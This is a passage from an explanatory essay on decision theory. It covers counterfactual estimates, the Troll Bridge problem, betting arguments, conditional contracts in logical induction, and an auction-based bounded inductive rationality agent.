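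It tries an action that looks worse only when it expects the value of the information to outweigh the expected loss. It doesn't explore at random, because random exploration eventually leads to disaster.

### The betting argument

Demski thinks the permissive theory is wrong, and Eisenstat eventually agreed. Demski argues that a bookie can take money from any agent whose counterfactual estimates differ from its conditional expectations. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* states this without setting out the bets, but a simple example with invented figures shows how they can work.

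Suppose an agent assigns probability 1/2 to taking some action. Its conditional expectation for the action is $6, and its counterfactual estimate is $8. The bookie buys and sells a contract that pays whatever the action pays. If the agent doesn't take the action, the contract is cancelled and all money is returned.

1. Before the decision, the bookie buys this contract from the agent for $6.10. The agent expects to pay out $6 if the contract doesn't lapse, so it accepts.
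2. At the moment of choice, the bookie offers to sell the agent the same contract for $7.90 if it takes the action. The agent estimates that the action would bring $8, so it accepts again.
3. If the agent takes the action, the two contracts cancel and it has lost $1.80. If it doesn't, both lapse.

Before the decision, the bookie can also offer an even 90-cent bet that the agent wins if it takes the action. With this bet added, the agent loses 90 cents whatever it does. If the agent's counterfactual estimate were below its conditional expectation, the bookie would make the same trades in the opposite direction.

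The weight this argument deserves is disputed. One reader doubted whether a bookie outside the situation tells us much about an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Another asked why an agent should care about trades that its environment never offers. Demski called the first position sensible and accepted the second point as a weakness. He defends this style of argument mainly because it leads to principles that look attractive for other reasons.

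If the argument is right, an agent loses money when its counterfactual estimates differ from its conditional expectations, but it refuses to cross the bridge when it derives those estimates by adding the action to its premises. Demski proposes making the estimates and the conditional expectations agree in every situation the agent actually meets, without computing one from the other. He calls this restrictive counterfactual decision theory. Its constraints should make the estimates approach the conditional expectations as the agent learns, but should not force them to follow every proof.

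### Bets about the action not taken

The permissive theory's single axiom is too weak to produce this learning. Demski's test case is Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, up to $10 in the large box and $1 in the small one. Let q be the probability that the agent takes only the large box. Two hypotheses compete:

- The physical hypothesis treats the contents as fixed, so taking only the large box would pay 10q and taking both would pay 10q + 1.
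- The logical hypothesis treats the prediction as following the choice, so taking only the large box would pay 10 and taking both would pay 1.

When the agent's choice is predictable, the hypotheses make the same prediction about the action it takes, so the agent learns nothing from the result. Their predictions differ when q is near a half. The logical hypothesis is then right about whichever action the agent takes, so we would expect traders who believe it to make money.

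Suppose the physical hypothesis determines the prices in a market for counterfactual payoffs, and q is 0.5. The payoff of taking only the large box is priced at $5, and the payoff of taking both is priced at $6. A trader who believes the logical hypothesis buys the first and sells the second.

| | The agent takes only the large box | The agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Bought at $5 | price goes to $10, gain of $5 | price goes to $0, loss of $5 |
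| Sold at $6 | price goes to $11, loss of $5 | price goes to $1, gain of $5 |
| Total if both contracts stand | $0 | $0 |
| Total if the contract on the untaken action lapses | +$5 | +$5 |

When the agent takes only the large box, q becomes 1, and the physical hypothesis implies that taking both boxes would have paid $11. Nothing can refute this, because the agent didn't take both. The trader's loss on that contract cancels the gain on the other. Demski says he tried and failed to show that the physical hypothesis would eventually lose its influence. He leaves open whether a cleverer trader could profit.

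Eisenstat once defended the agent that keeps the physical hypothesis, arguing that it might believe the predictor fills the box only when the agent is experimenting, which no experiment could disprove. Demski accepts that an agent with this suspicion can't learn, but doesn't think the suspicion justifies a learning rule that protects the physical hypothesis in the ordinary problem.

### Contracts that proofs do not settle

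Contracts that lapse would let the logical hypothesis win, as the last row of the table shows. A logical inductor's conditional prices already provide contracts of this kind, but proofs constrain these prices. If PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion, a share in "the agent crosses and the bridge holds" becomes worthless. The conditional price of a safe crossing then goes to 0, and the agent refuses to cross.

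Demski therefore wants a conditional contract that traders can't assemble from shares in ordinary sentences. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the agent crosses safely and nothing if the bridge explodes, and returns the buyer's money if the agent stays. Its price is 95 cents when a proof of the explosion appears. A trader who believes the proof sells, but gains the 95 cents only if the agent crosses and the bridge explodes, and loses 5 cents if the agent crosses safely. Traders who keep betting on the proof would lose money on every safe crossing, and the price would come to reflect how past crossings turned out.

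This restricts the influence of proofs more narrowly than capping all the traders' orders does, because the market can still set the price of every proved sentence to $1. But Demski concedes that the arrangement "sounds like a huge hack", and it departs from the usual definition of conditional probability as a ratio. Philosophers have rejected that definition because it fails for conditions with probability 0, but as far as Demski knows, they still accept the ratio's value wherever it can be computed. He would reject some of those values too.

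The agent would probably need the chicken rule again, because a contract about an action it never takes always lapses, so its price could be anything. Demski argues that the rule causes no problem here. If the agent crosses even though PA proves that crossing yields −10, either the chicken rule or a high contract price may have made it cross. A high price is a good reason to cross, so the troll need not act, and the Löbian argument still fails.

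Nobody in these discussions had built such a contract. Demski recalls that he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat thought someone had once worked out something similar for logical induction, but they couldn't quickly reconstruct it. He suspects that it responded to proofs anyway.

### Learning what crossing does

The proposal also needs a reason to expect the estimates to become accurate. Demski argues that if an agent's counterfactual estimate and conditional expectation for crossing kept disagreeing, it would be worth crossing to find out which was right. An agent that cares enough about future rounds would therefore cross infinitely often, and its estimate would come to match what it observed. This works only if the agent gets good information about its payoffs and does not fear that crossing could do irreparable harm.

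A guarantee of this kind would settle the original problem and others like it. The agent at the bridge never learns what crossing does because it refuses to try. If a theorem ensured that an agent tests each action often enough, no argument that deters the agent from an action could succeed for ever. Demski has not proved such a theorem. For the permissive theory, he expects it would also have to exclude problems like Newcomb's, where an action's reward depends on which action the agent takes.

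A reader pointed out that the theory also permits the opposite belief. An agent could be certain that crossing yields −10 and never try it. By its own reasoning it would be right, because it would cross only through a fault, and the bridge would then explode. Demski replies to such cases that a good theory should make an agent learn to cross from repeated experience of the bridge. An agent with only one chance would still depend on its initial estimate.

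### A troll for the new system

Even if someone built the contracts, the troll could instead target whatever system produces the counterfactual estimates. The same reader called this system X and imagined a troll that destroys the bridge if X is inconsistent. Suppose X can reason about the agent's code, and the agent crosses only when X proves that crossing yields 10, or at least that it yields no less than staying.

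1. Suppose X proves that crossing pays −10, and the agent crosses.
2. By the agent's code, X must also have proved that crossing pays something better.
3. X is therefore inconsistent, the troll destroys the bridge, and crossing pays −10.
4. So if X proves that crossing pays −10, then it does. If X satisfies the conditions for Löb's theorem, it proves that crossing pays −10.

Keeping X separate from PA does not help, because the agent still acts on X's results. X avoids the problem only if it lacks some feature of PA that the argument uses. The reader concluded that an agent could then use that weaker logic for all its reasoning and wouldn't need two systems.

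Demski's first reply is that X can be extremely weak. The permissive theory requires so little of counterfactual estimates that X may be unable to carry out the argument. This answers the objection as the reader stated it, but Demski agreed that there is a further danger, because a system that starts with no logic can learn some. A market without built-in logic would become vulnerable if it came to rely strongly on something like PA. In Demski's own scheme, the wrong initial distribution of wealth among the traders could have the same effect.

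He then described his aim more modestly, as a definition of rationality broad enough to permit crossing. If refusing to cross is irrational, he would want constraints on X that rule out refusing, but he said, "I don't have any proposal for that."

The two also disagreed about whether the original argument contains a mistake. Demski thinks the mistake is to infer, from a proof that the agent doesn't both cross and get 10, that the agent would not get 10 if it crossed. The reader answered that the new argument takes place entirely within X and doesn't use this inference. The reader added that a system designed to learn good inferences will learn this argument too, unless someone can find the bad step in it.

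Demski has a better answer to another troll, which destroys the bridge whenever the agent crosses on an estimate that differs from its conditional expectation. That troll punishes everyone who departs from evidential decision theory, and evidential agents don't cross, so no agent can succeed. The troll that checks X for inconsistency is harder to dismiss. By Demski's own test, a reason is dumb if supporters of the decision theory would agree that it is, and a supporter of counterfactual estimates would surely agree that an estimate from an inconsistent system is a dumb reason to cross. Whether the problem returns therefore depends on how X works, and nobody in the discussion specified an X that learns from experience and cannot come to accept the argument.

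### Other places to stop the argument

Jessica Taylor, a co-author of *Reflective Oracles*, holds a view she calls counterfactual nonrealism. Demski finds it close to his subjective theory, but thinks she combines it with the idea that an agent should evaluate an action by adding that action to what the agent knows. He keeps the two separate because evaluating actions this way leads the agent to refuse to cross the bridge.

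Taylor's other alternative lets the agent's source code depend on its action. If an agent sees itself do something that its supposed code would not do, it learns that it has different code, so it never has to imagine a program giving an output that the program doesn't give. In the bridge problem, "I cross" would then be evidence for a program that crosses, perhaps for good reasons, instead of evidence for a fault in a program that normally stays. But the agent can't treat its code as known while it deliberates, and someone still has to say which program it would have had, which is close to the original question of what would follow if it crossed.

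Readers of the Troll Bridge posts suggested giving the agent an extra action, "stop thinking about this", or letting it return to its earlier beliefs after finding a harmful proof. Demski replied that the harmful proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other beliefs are still poor. An agent that returned to its earlier beliefs would find the same proof again unless it kept some record of what had happened, and that record could itself reveal the proof.

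Another reader thought that an agent never fully believes it will follow its own rule, because something random could always go wrong. If the agent might cross by accident, then crossing despite a proof does not show that its logic is inconsistent, and the Löbian argument fails. But a troll that punishes accidental crossings restores the argument, as it did for agents that explore at random.

### Hypotheses that bid with promises

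*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that makes no estimates for actions it doesn't take. The agent faces a sequence of decisions, and only the chosen option has a defined reward. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get as a number between 0 and 1. It compares itself with a list of hypotheses, each an efficient program that recommends an option and promises a reward.

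A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many rounds, the agent must have evidence against it from testing it. The agent tests a hypothesis by doing what it recommends, and over those tests the total of rewards minus promises must fall without limit.

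Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but it cannot bid more than its wealth. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays what it promised, and receives the reward. Suppose a hypothesis has a wealth of 2 and promises 0.9. If the reward is 1, its wealth rises to 2.1. If the reward is 0, its wealth falls to 1.1. A second failure leaves it with 0.2, too little to outbid a hypothesis that reliably promises 0.5.

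Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis number i on round n. The total allowance per round shrinks towards 0, so it has no lasting effect on the average. But each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, so a hypothesis that has lost everything can eventually be tested again.

This handles a problem in which an agent who knows the consequences of all its options cannot choose optimally. One option pays a half for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain half on that round, and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent chooses, the other would have paid more. For the inductive agent, the hypothesis "take the certain half, and expect a half" always predicts the reward correctly. The agent can't keep rejecting it, so its estimate of its reward eventually stays at a half or more. Since it mustn't overestimate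 on average, it has to earn that much, which requires taking the certain half on nearly every round.

The same reasoning gives a general theorem. If an efficient program can identify an option on each round and a lower bound on the reward for taking it, then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those bounds. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that the agent learns to take only the large box in Newcomb's problem.

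They do not discuss Troll Bridge, but the theorem applies to it. Let the reward be 0 for an explosion, 0.5 for staying and 1 for a safe crossing. If PA is consistent and the troll blows up the bridge only when PA is inconsistent, every crossing earns 1, so the agent's average reward approaches 1 and it crosses on nearly every round. A hypothesis might promise very little for crossing because of a proof that crossing is disastrous, but that can't prevent another hypothesis from bidding high and promising a reward that the agent then receives. The agent thus takes one box, as an evidential agent would, and also crosses the bridge.

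### A troll that punishes tests

If an agent learns by testing, we can pose a problem in which a troll punishes tests. The paper does not describe such a troll, so what follows is an inference from its two conditions.

In the auction, every round is a test of the winning hypothesis, so a troll that punishes all tests destroys the bridge on every crossing. The agent learns not to cross in nearly every round and gets an average of 0.5. That is the best it can do, and its low estimate for crossing is correct.

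The conditions also allow agents that reserve a few rounds for tests. Suppose the troll can tell which these are and destroys the bridge only on them. Two very different agents then satisfy the definition:

- One crosses on every round and estimates 1. No hypothesis can promise more than 1, so the agent never has to test any, and the bridge always holds.
- The other normally stays, with an estimate that settles towards 0.5, and crosses only on increasingly rare test rounds. Every test of crossing ends in an explosion, so each hypothesis that promises a good crossing builds up a record of failure, and the agent has its reason to reject it.

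The theorem doesn't rule out the second agent, because it counts only the rewards of crossings that the agent makes, and all of those end in explosions. So the troll can keep some agents of this kind from crossing, but not all of them. Whether the agent crosses depends on its initial beliefs, as it does for the exploring agents that have no logic. This is a weaker failure than the original one, in which the agent refuses to cross whatever its initial beliefs.

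Testing has the same drawback as random exploration. Unless the agent's estimates are already as high as the rewards a hypothesis predicts, it has to follow the hypothesis repeatedly, even one that recommends dangerous actions, until the hypothesis's record is bad enough to reject it. Even one test of a button that destroys the world would be catastrophic. Demski wanted to avoid this by having the agent experiment only when it judged the information worth the risk.

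The inductive agent also falls short of what Demski asked for in Troll Bridge, because it assigns no probabilities to mathematical sentences and so has no beliefs for a proof to correct. He suspects that learning agents without explicit logic may handle Troll Bridge well but teach us little about how a logical reasoner should. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a stronger version of their criterion could imply the kind of coherence logical inductors achieve. If a stronger criterion also made the agent's promises follow proofs, the Löbian argument might apply again.
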